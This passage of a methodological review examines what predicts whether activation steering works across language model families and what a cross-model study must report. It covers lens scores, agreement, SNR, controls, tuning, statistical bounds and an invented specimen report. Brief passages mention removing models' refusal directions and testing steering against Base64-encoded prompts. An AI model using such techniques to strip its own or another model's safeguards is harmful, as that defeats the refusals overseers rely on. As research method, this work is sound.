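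A trained probe was a poor predictor of the best layer to steer. Billa's probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. For prompts that continue a sequence, such as the months of the year, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The gap was much smaller on arithmetic, where the increases were 0.113 and 0.130.

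The 93% figure may be less impressive than it sounds. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November". If the probes had to separate those prompts from all the others, always guessing "not November" would be 98% accurate. AUROC would better measure what the probes had detected.

### Which concepts respond?

The lens score also predicts which concepts will respond to steering. Billa tested this with pairs of possible answers, such as Europe and Asia or hot and cold, using the same number of prompts for each answer and similar wording throughout. Billa compared each concept's highest lens score at any layer with its largest steering effect at any layer.

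| Model | Rank correlation, all concepts | Only concepts with a lens score above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 (9 concepts) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.52 (12 concepts) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 (10 concepts) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.86 (13 concepts) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.84 (14 concepts) |

The first column overstates how precise the predictions are, because of a floor effect. About half the concepts have scores near zero and barely respond to steering, so they produce a high correlation even if the score predicts little about the rest. Among concepts with higher scores, the correlations for Pythia and Gemma are too weak to be statistically significant with so few concepts. Billa attributes the weaker results to model size, but the smallest model in the table, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, has the strongest correlation. A difference between families would fit these numbers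 at least as well.

Some concepts have a high lens score but do not respond to steering. In Gemma 2 2B, the score for even and odd numbers is 0.27, but steering raises the target's probability by less than 0.01. When Billa passed this steering vector through the output layer, more than 13,000 other tokens ranked above "odd". The lens score measures whether the model's answer is readable, but a steering vector computed as a difference of means may still not point towards that answer.

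Lens scores from one model also predict steering in another. Gemma 2 2B's scores correlate with steering effects in Llama 3.1 8B at 0.88, slightly higher than with Gemma's own effects (0.86). Researchers can therefore screen concepts on a small model. But this also suggests that the score mostly measures a property of the concept, which fits Tan and colleagues' conclusion that steerability depends more on the dataset than on the model.

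The lens score may partly measure whether the model knows the answer. On prompts that Gemma 2 2B answered correctly, the score at the best layer was between 0.47 and 0.95, depending on the task. On prompts it got wrong, the score was at most 0.17. Comparing the lens score with the model's ordinary accuracy would show whether the lens improves predictions across concepts.

### Steering when the lens shows nothing

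Nadaf expected function vectors to fail wherever the logit lens could not find the right answer. For the 12 tasks and six models compared earlier, Nadaf counted steering as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10%, and the lens as successful if, at some layer, the right token was among the ten most likely for more than 10% of prompts.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
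| Lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

In the ten surprising cases, steering worked although the lens found almost nothing. When the Llama 3.1 8B base model was asked to name capital cities, steering at layer 4 reached up to 88% accuracy, but the lens never found more than 5.6% of the answers.

This is consistent with Billa's results because the vectors do different jobs. Billa's vector promotes the same answer, such as "9", on every prompt. A function vector for capitals has to produce Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan, so it cannot work by promoting one token. Nadaf passed function vectors with accuracies above 90% through the output layer and got mostly meaningless fragments, such as "deo" and "aber". Function vectors seem to act as instructions that later layers carry out, which would explain why they often work best at layers 2 to 8, where Billa's vectors have no effect. The lens score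 is therefore a reasonable guide for vectors that promote a particular word, but not for function vectors.

Some of the ten cases may also be measurement errors. In principle, the lens at the last layer gives the model's own prediction, so it should show the answer after successful steering. But on a task that asks for a word's first letter, steering gave Llama's base model an average accuracy of 36%, while the lens found the right token on at most 3.5% of steered prompts at any layer. Steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the next few tokens, while the lens test accepts only one specific token. If that token is "Paris" and the model produces the token for "Paris" with a space in front, the lens test marks a correct answer as wrong.

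Nadaf tried two stronger ways of reading the activations. A version of the lens that rescales and shifts each entry closed only one of 14 gaps. A small neural network closed the gap in five of the ten cases in the table, which Nadaf takes as evidence that the answers were present in a nonlinear form. But the network was trained on the target tokens, so it could also have succeeded by learning to predict tokens the model would not output.

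Nadaf reports that steering Mistral's instruction-tuned model to name the colours of objects raised the share of answers the lens found from 1% to 92%. In Llama and Gemma, steering hardly changed the lens results on the tasks where the lens had failed. Nadaf suggests that function vectors write the answer into Mistral's activations but redirect later computation in the other two families. Tokenizers that treat leading spaces differently could produce the same pattern. Checking which tokens each steered model produced would help decide between the two explanations.

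### Agreement and separation in the training examples

Other predictors use only the examples from which a researcher builds the steering vector. Suppose each pair of examples i has an activation difference dᵢ, and the steering vector v is the mean of these differences. Directional agreement is

agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, v).

It is 1 if all the differences point the same way. Separation measures how far apart the two classes are along v, relative to their spread. If m₊ and m₋ are the mean scores of the positive and negative examples along v, and s₊² and s₋² are the variances of those scores, then

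d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2).

In the toy model from the first section, pairing the flattering answers (4, 5) and (6, 7) with the frank answers (1, 3) and (3, 1) gives the differences (3, 2) and (3, 6). Their cosines with the steering vector (3, 4) are 0.94 and 0.98, so agreement, the mean of the two, is 0.96. Along the vector, the flattering answers score 32 and 46, with mean 39 and variance 49. The frank answers score 15 and 13, with mean 14 and variance 1. d′ is therefore 25/5 = 5.

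Now suppose the two differences for another concept are (5, 0) and (−3, 4). Each has length 5, but they partly cancel, so the steering vector is (1, 2), with a length of only 2.2. Agreement falls to 0.45. Adding this vector moves an activation only partly in the direction of either difference.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering works better on datasets with higher agreement and better separation. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports the full experiment on 36 datasets, in which both measures predicted larger average effects and fewer test questions on which steering backfired. The experiment used only layer 13 of Llama 2 7B's chat model, so it can show which behaviours are easier to steer, but not which layers or models are.

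Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models, 38 datasets and many layers. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations),

where total variance is the sum of the variances of all entries. In the toy model, it is 25/(2 + 2) = 6.25. They measured steerability as Tan and colleagues did, per unit of steering strength. The table shows its rank correlation with agreement and SNR.

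| Model | Agreement | SNR | SNR, controlling for layer | SNR, controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

In every model family, SNR predicts both which datasets will respond to steering (controlling for layer) and which layer to use (controlling for dataset), but in five of the six models it is clearly better at predicting the dataset. The correlations are lower in the larger model of each family.

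Steering strength may explain some of these correlations. Braun used raw vectors, as did Bhattarai and Alhanai, so a dataset whose differences cancel gets a shorter vector and therefore weaker steering. In Braun's most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones they were more than four times as long. On the 26 personality and attitude datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the squared length of the vector alone had a rank correlation with steerability of 0.44 to 0.74. Strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because weaker steering should shrink the effect without making it backfire on more questions. Repeating both studies at a fixed relative strength would show how much of the correlation remains.

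Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested why SNR might predict steering. They generated artificial activations from a known concept direction plus random amounts of other features, and computed a difference of means from 400 pairs. SNR correlated at 0.91 with how closely the resulting vector matched the true direction. They suggest that steering works when the examples are clean enough to recover the right direction.

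That explanation fits Braun's results less well. In the artificial data, the other features average out, so more examples would give a better vector even at the same SNR. Braun found that vectors for most datasets barely changed after about 150 pairs, although those for the least steerable datasets took longer to settle. Unreliable steering in a dataset with a stable vector must have another cause, such as a behaviour that does not correspond to a single direction.

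Agreement is also a poor guide for choosing between prompt formats. When Braun added instructions or worked examples to the training prompts, the differences agreed much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better on average. Comparing agreement across model families is therefore informative only if the prompts have the same format.

### Predicting the result from the first few tokens

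Another approach is to start steering and predict the result before the model finishes its answer. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers covering 150 concepts, such as using emojis or writing like a lawyer. A language model labelled each answer as understeered if it lacked the concept, successful if it expressed the concept coherently, or oversteered if it no longer answered the prompt.

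The predictor uses activations from up to the first six tokens of a steered answer. It runs the same tokens through the model without steering, then measures how far the activations differ and how closely the difference follows the steering vector. A set of decision trees then predicts one of the three labels. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the labels. A perfect predictor would score 1.

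| Model | Successful answers | F1, familiar concepts | F1, new concepts | F1, new concepts, using only vector length and strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 19% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The predictor works about equally well in all three families. When it mislabels a successful answer, it most often labels it understeered. It is most useful for choosing the strength for a particular prompt and concept. Fan and colleagues used it to rank 45 strengths and tried up to 20 of them. They found a successful strength almost as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

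The success rates are averages over all strengths tested, including many that were too weak or too strong, so they do not show which models are easier to steer. The order also depends on the method. Steering with difference-of-means vectors succeeded more often in Qwen than in Llama, but steering with vectors taken from probes succeeded less often in Qwen (11% of cases) than in Llama (18%).

Fan and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. They tested the predictors on new concepts and, in Qwen, tested whether they transferred between the two types of vector. They did not test transfer to a new model. A researcher with a new model would therefore have to label many steered answers first, unless a predictor from another family turned out to work.

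### Can any of these measures predict which model will steer?

The most relevant test so far is Billa's comparison of five sizes of Pythia, all trained on the same data. The table shows averages over 23 concepts. Its last row shows the correlation between lens score and steering effect across concepts within each model.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens score | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
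| Steering effect | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Correlation within model | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The lens score rises with every increase in size, but the steering effect does not. The 410M model responds to steering as strongly as the 6.9B model, although its lens score is much lower. Across the five models, the rank correlation between the first two rows is only 0.4, which could easily be due to chance. Billa also reports that the number of steerable concepts rises from five to nine, but that count includes every concept with a lens score above 0.1, whether or not steering worked.

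More encouragingly, in one comparison between families, steering worked better in the model with the higher lens score. For the choice between Europe and Asia, Gemma 2 2B had a lens score of 0.41 and steering raised the target's probability by 0.20, while Llama 3.1 8B had a score of 0.70 and an increase of 0.77. We would expect this if the score predicted differences between models, but the comparison covers only one concept, and the two models also differ in size.

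The evidence on SNR is similarly indirect. When Bhattarai and Alhanai combined all six models, the ordinary correlation between SNR and steerability was 0.76, about the same as within individual models. If some models were much easier to steer for reasons unrelated to SNR, combining them should have weakened the correlation. But most of the variation could come from differences between datasets and layers, which would keep the combined correlation high even if SNR did not predict which models are easier to steer.

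A direct test would compare models on the same concept. Researchers would compute the lens score, agreement and SNR for that concept in models from many families, then find each model's best layer and relative strength. If one of these measures predicted which models responded most strongly at those settings, and did so better than unsteered accuracy does, it would help explain why families differ.

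## What must a study report to support a claim about models in general?

To support a claim about models in general, a study has to test a method in many model families, tune it with equal care in each, and report the families where it failed. The study also needs controls that separate the effect of the chosen direction from the effects of disturbing a model or of searching until something works.

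### Four rules for comparing models

Wu and colleagues followed four rules in their audit of 17 models.

| Rule | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Choose layers, strengths and neurons on one set of data and score them on another | A lucky setting looks like a real effect |
| Express strength as a fraction of activation length | One number stands for a large dose in one model and a small dose in another |
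| Check that a vector favours its own concept over a similar one, that the similar concept's vector does the reverse, and that random vectors do neither | A general disturbance looks like control of a concept |
| Compare scores with those from shuffled labels or made-up concepts, and give confidence intervals | Noise looks like a trend or a difference between models |

Following the first rule can greatly change a result. When Wu and colleagues picked the neurons that best distinguished a concept in one model, the separation d′ was about 6 on the data used to pick them and about 2 on new data.

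*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares two choices of tokens for computing a steering vector. For each of five random splits of the questions, the researchers chose layers and steering strength on one part and measured success on the other. Using the last token of the prompt instead of an average over the answer raised the success rate by 0.20 in Llama, 0.29 in Qwen and 0.28 in Gemma, and all three intervals excluded zero. Because the researchers tuned and tested on separate questions, the advantage does not come from tuning on the test questions.

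Dividing steering strength by a model's activation length makes models more comparable, but not fully. Pinto measured the strength at which steering reaches half its maximum effect in ordinary chat. It was 4.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, 33 in one test on Qwen 2.5 7B, and about 2,320 in Gemma 3 12B. Across six combinations of model and steering task, the highest value was 479 times the lowest before this division and 22 times the lowest after it.

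*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) adjusts the strength of every vector, real or random, until it changes the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount, a KL divergence of about 0.1. This makes the random vectors a stricter control than matching them by length, because a random vector of equal length may disturb a model much less than the real one. In Qwen3 14B, the matched random vectors had on average 26.5% of the effect of a vector meant to reduce sycophancy. The match holds only for the neutral prompts chosen, so a study has to publish them.

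The number of random vectors also matters. If b out of B random vectors do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

With five random vectors, p cannot be lower than about 0.17, even if the real vector beats them all. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random vectors. Luo and colleagues used 320 of each type because they made three comparisons and required significance at the 1% level. Five can still be enough to estimate the average effect of a random vector. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, the main standardized effect stayed between 4.84 and 5.06 whichever of five random vectors the researchers subtracted.

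A control should also cover the case where the behaviour would be wrong. Luo and colleagues wanted their vector to make models correct mistaken users, so they wrote two prompts for each fact, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with two automatic scores. In all four combinations of model and score, steering favoured the right answer when the user was wrong. In every combination except Qwen on one of the scores, it also made the model less likely to agree with a user who was right, so the vector may simply have made the models contradict people.

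The ranking of the two models reversed when three people rated their written answers. When the user was mistaken, steering raised the share of answers that stated the correct fact by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek and 2 in Qwen. It did no clear harm in either model when the user was right. Which model seems steerable therefore depends on the score, and a general claim should hold for more than one score.

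### Equal tuning and whole curves

The amount of tuning can determine which method or model looks better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning, and found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) then used a supervised procedure to select and label the autoencoder features, which brought their performance close to that of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices. A model can likewise look worse than others because it received less tuning.

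Searching the same settings in every model does not guarantee equal tuning. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In each model, it searched every second layer between 25% and 80% depth, and for methods that add a vector, it tried whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3. Two of these methods improved factual accuracy by roughly 50% in Llama, but almost nothing worked in Gemma or Qwen. The models may really differ, but because the coefficients were not scaled to each model, the search may also have covered a wider range of effective steering strengths in Llama. Extending the search in every model until the output becomes incoherent would settle this.

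A study should publish the effect at every strength it tests, not just the best one. When OLMo 2 7B acted as a tool-using agent, Pinto measured a steering effect of 0.995 at a strength of 30 and about zero at 43, where the text had broken down. Someone who tested only the higher strength would conclude that the model does not respond to steering. Pinto requires at least five strengths that cover at least a fourfold range and lie on both sides of the half-maximum point. Only one of the 25 pairs of curves in Pinto's earlier work met this standard.

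A practical reason to test a single strength is that users will not retune a vector for every prompt. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore choose a strength on separate data and keep it fixed while they change the prompts. In one test they steered models towards refusal on multiple-choice questions, then encoded the questions in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. The table shows the average probability of the target answer. The last column shows their measure of robustness, the encoded score divided by the normal steered score.

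| Model | No steering | Steering | Steering, encoded questions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% |

Gemma is the only one of these models to pass the benchmark's robustness test, but all four score about 0.5 on encoded questions, roughly what guessing between two options would give. Gemma keeps a larger share of its score because it started with a lower one. Comparing steered and unsteered models on the same encoded questions would avoid this problem.

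### Side effects and prompting

Steering can have opposite side effects in different families. Siu and colleagues steered models against hallucination, so that they contradicted the supplied text less often, then asked them to agree or disagree with political opinions. Gemma 2 2B's answers moved to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right. The shifts were largest without a filter that rejects steering settings with a large effect on ordinary text. A study of only one of these models could have reported a political side effect and been wrong about its direction in the other.

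Prompting is the natural baseline because it takes little effort and needs no access to activations. It also helps explain why steering fails. If a model shows the behaviour when prompted but not when steered, the problem lies in the steering. If it shows the behaviour in neither case, it may lack the ability.

Steering performs worse relative to prompting in some models than in others. In *AxBench*, a learned steering method called ReFT-r1 came close to prompting on Gemma 2 2B but fell well behind it on Gemma 2 9B. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two models, using 15 measures of success, side effects and reliability. No activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting did without causing more side effects overall.

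The table shows part of their results for 50 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. A language model rated each quality from 0 to 2. A-PSR is a learned method that steers at every layer and adjusts its strength from token to token.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

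A gain of 0.31 from a difference-of-means vector might look like a success if the table omitted the first row, and A-PSR would look better than prompting if it omitted the last two columns.

Neither benchmark shows whether prompting beats steering outside Gemma 2. Even comparisons between the two Gemma models are uncertain, because Yang and colleagues applied single-layer steering methods at layer 20 in both, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but 48% of the way through the 9B model.

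### Reporting the models that failed

Excluding a model for a good reason can still change the size of an effect. Armstrong and colleagues excluded Gemma 2 27B when they averaged how well carried directions removed refusal, because removing the model's own refusal direction made every response repetitive. With Gemma 2 27B included, the improvement from adding task prompts to the map shrinks from 11 percentage points to 3. They decided on the exclusion after the main experiment, but they name the model, explain their reason and report both sets of results, so readers can judge whether the exclusion was justified.

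A failure to steer a model is more informative if the study also shows that the same setup can steer that model on an easy task. Luo and colleagues steered models to continue English text in French, which worked in both Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. If this task fails in a new model, the researcher should suspect the code or the settings first. In a separate experiment, a vector computed to favour correct answers shifted Qwen3 14B towards them but Gemma 3 27B away from them. Luo and colleagues did not run the French test on Gemma, so the Gemma result is harder to interpret.

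### Why the family is the unit

More prompts give a more precise estimate for the models tested, but they reveal nothing about other families. Suppose a method's true effect varies between families with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and individual prompts within a family vary with a standard deviation of 40. With F families and n prompts in each, the standard error of the average effect is

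√(12²/F + 40²/(F × n)).

With three families and 400 prompts each, the standard error is 7.0 points. Using four times as many prompts reduces it only to 6.95, while testing three more families reduces it to 5.0. A researcher who treated the original 1,200 prompts as independent would report a standard error of about 1.2 points and be far too confident.

Pairs of models cause the same problem. In the transfer experiments of Armstrong and colleagues, each of the 11 models appears in 20 of the 110 pairs, so one unusual model can affect 20 results. To allow for this, they used a bootstrap that repeatedly draws 11 models from the original 11, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the average each time. The middle 95% of these averages gives the 95% confidence interval.

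Resampling models gave intervals two to three times as wide as resampling pairs did. For refusal directions transferred using the map fitted on ordinary questions, the interval for average recovery ran from 37% to 70%. Even this interval may be too narrow for a claim about families, because nine of the 11 models are from Llama, Qwen or Gemma, and models within a family may behave alike.

The number of families also limits what a perfect record can show. If a method works in a share p of all families, the chance that it works in n families drawn at random is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

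p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Families tested, all successful | Lower bound on the share where the method works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |

Three successes out of three are therefore compatible with a method that fails in most families. Testing five models, the number in Agarwal's test of steering across architectures, would give a lower bound of 55% on the share of families where the method works, but only if each model came from a different family and the method worked in all five. One failure among the five would reduce that bound to 34%.

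These bounds are generous because they assume that researchers sample families at random and that every recorded success is real. Researchers usually choose popular models with public weights, and the families are not independent because developers sometimes train models on the outputs of each other's models. A study can avoid some of these assumptions by naming a narrower population, such as chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters released in 2025.

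### Leaving one family out

Leave-one-family-out testing shows whether a recipe works on a model family that wasn't used to choose it. The researcher picks the settings using all families but one, applies them unchanged to the remaining family, and repeats this for each family. All sizes of a family have to be left out together, or the recipe could be tuned on one Qwen model and tested on another.

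An average over several model families may not predict the result in another family, as the refusal experiments of Armstrong and colleagues show. Suppose a researcher wants one depth for all models and has results for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3-mini. Their highest refusal rates on harmless prompts average 98.3% at 75% depth and 98.0% at 50% depth, so the researcher picks 75%. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the highest rate is 6% at 75% depth and 100% at 50% depth.

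A study should say whether it claims that a fixed recipe works across model families or that the method works after tuning. If the fixed recipe fails on a left-out family, that counts against the first claim. To test the second, the researcher can tune the method on the left-out family too, as long as the search procedure stays the same and the test questions are new.

The same test works for measures that predict how a model will respond. Pinto tried to predict how the half-maximum strength changes when a model goes from chatting to acting as an agent. With four families, each left out in turn, Pinto's predictor had an average error of 0.28. Predicting the average of the other families gave an average error of 9.4, and a predictor based on logit-lens accuracy gave 68.8.

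Pinto then registered a prediction for a new family before testing it. The predictor implied that Gemma 3 12B would need stronger steering as an agent than in chat, but it needed only 62% of the chat strength. Leaving out one family at a time had not revealed the problem, perhaps because the idea for the predictor came from families Pinto had already studied. Predicting the result for a new family is a harder and more convincing test than leaving out a family already studied.

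### What can a small group afford?

Splitting the questions into two sets, dividing strength by activation length and listing the failures require no extra computing. Tuning and controls are also practical when answers are short. A search over five layers and six strengths with 100 questions takes 3,000 answers per model, and testing 19 random vectors on 300 questions takes another 5,700. Armstrong and colleagues ran their whole study on two graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each, storing the weights of the two largest models, each with at least 70 billion parameters, at reduced precision.

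Measuring side effects can take much more compute, because each benchmark has to run again for every vector and strength. Yang and colleagues ran the less demanding benchmarks on 500 concepts and the more demanding ones on 50. A small group could reduce the work further by measuring fluency, relevance and performance on one general exam at the chosen strength only. Matching the disturbance caused by every random vector, as Luo and colleagues do, is harder for a small group because each vector needs its own search. This matching matters most for claims that an effect is specific to one direction.

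A group that can test only four models and wants to make a general claim should choose similarly sized models from four families rather than four sizes of one family.

A single-model study is enough when the claim is about that model, as when a company tests a safety measure on the model it plans to release. Such a study can also show that something can happen, or refute a claim that something happens in every model. It still needs separate test data, random vectors and a prompting baseline, and its title should name the model.

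### A specimen report

The following study and its numbers are invented. It tests whether a steering vector makes chat models answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Models | One chat model of 7 to 9 billion parameters from each of four families, A to D, chosen for popularity before any tests |
| Vector | Difference of means at the last prompt token, from 200 pairs of prompts |
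| Tuning | Five depths and six relative strengths in every model, on 100 questions |
| Unit of strength | Fraction of the median activation length at that layer, without the first token |
| Test data | 300 new unanswerable questions and 300 answerable ones |
| Controls | 19 random vectors of the same length |
| Prompting baseline | Best of five instructions, chosen on the tuning questions |
| Success, defined in advance | A gain of at least 10 points that beats every random vector, with at most 5 points more wrongly declined questions and at most 2 points lost on MMLU |
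| Published with the report | Results for all 30 settings in each model |

| Invented result | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best depth and relative strength | 50%, 0.4 | 70%, 0.2 | 50%, 0.2 | 60%, 0.6 |
| Admits not knowing, no steering | 22% | 31% | 18% | 27% |
| Admits not knowing, steering | 58% | 55% | 49% | 33% |
| Gain in points (95% interval) | 36 (29 to 43) | 24 (16 to 32) | 31 (24 to 38) | 6 (−1 to 13) |
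| Largest gain from a random vector | 5 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Admits not knowing, prompting | 61% | 52% | 63% | 49% |
| Change in answerable questions wrongly declined | +3 | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| Change in MMLU score | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.8 | −0.4 |
| Gain with settings chosen on the other three families | 21 | 8 | 26 | 2 |
| Success | yes | yes | yes | no |

The average gain is 24 points. Its 95% interval is 21 to 28 if we treat the 1,200 unanswerable questions as independent, but 3 to 45 if we treat the four families as the sample. The method worked in three of the four families, so the 95% lower bound on the share of families where it works is 25%, the value of p that solves 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.05.

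These results would not justify the claim that steering makes language models admit ignorance, or even that it does so in most families. Nor would they show that D has no direction for uncertainty, since prompting works there and a different vector might too. A justified summary would be:

"With settings tuned separately for each family, the vector made chat models admit ignorance more often in three of the four families tested. No setting tried had a clear effect in the fourth. With settings chosen on other families, the gain was at least 10 points in only two families. Prompting worked about as well as steering in two families and better in the other two."
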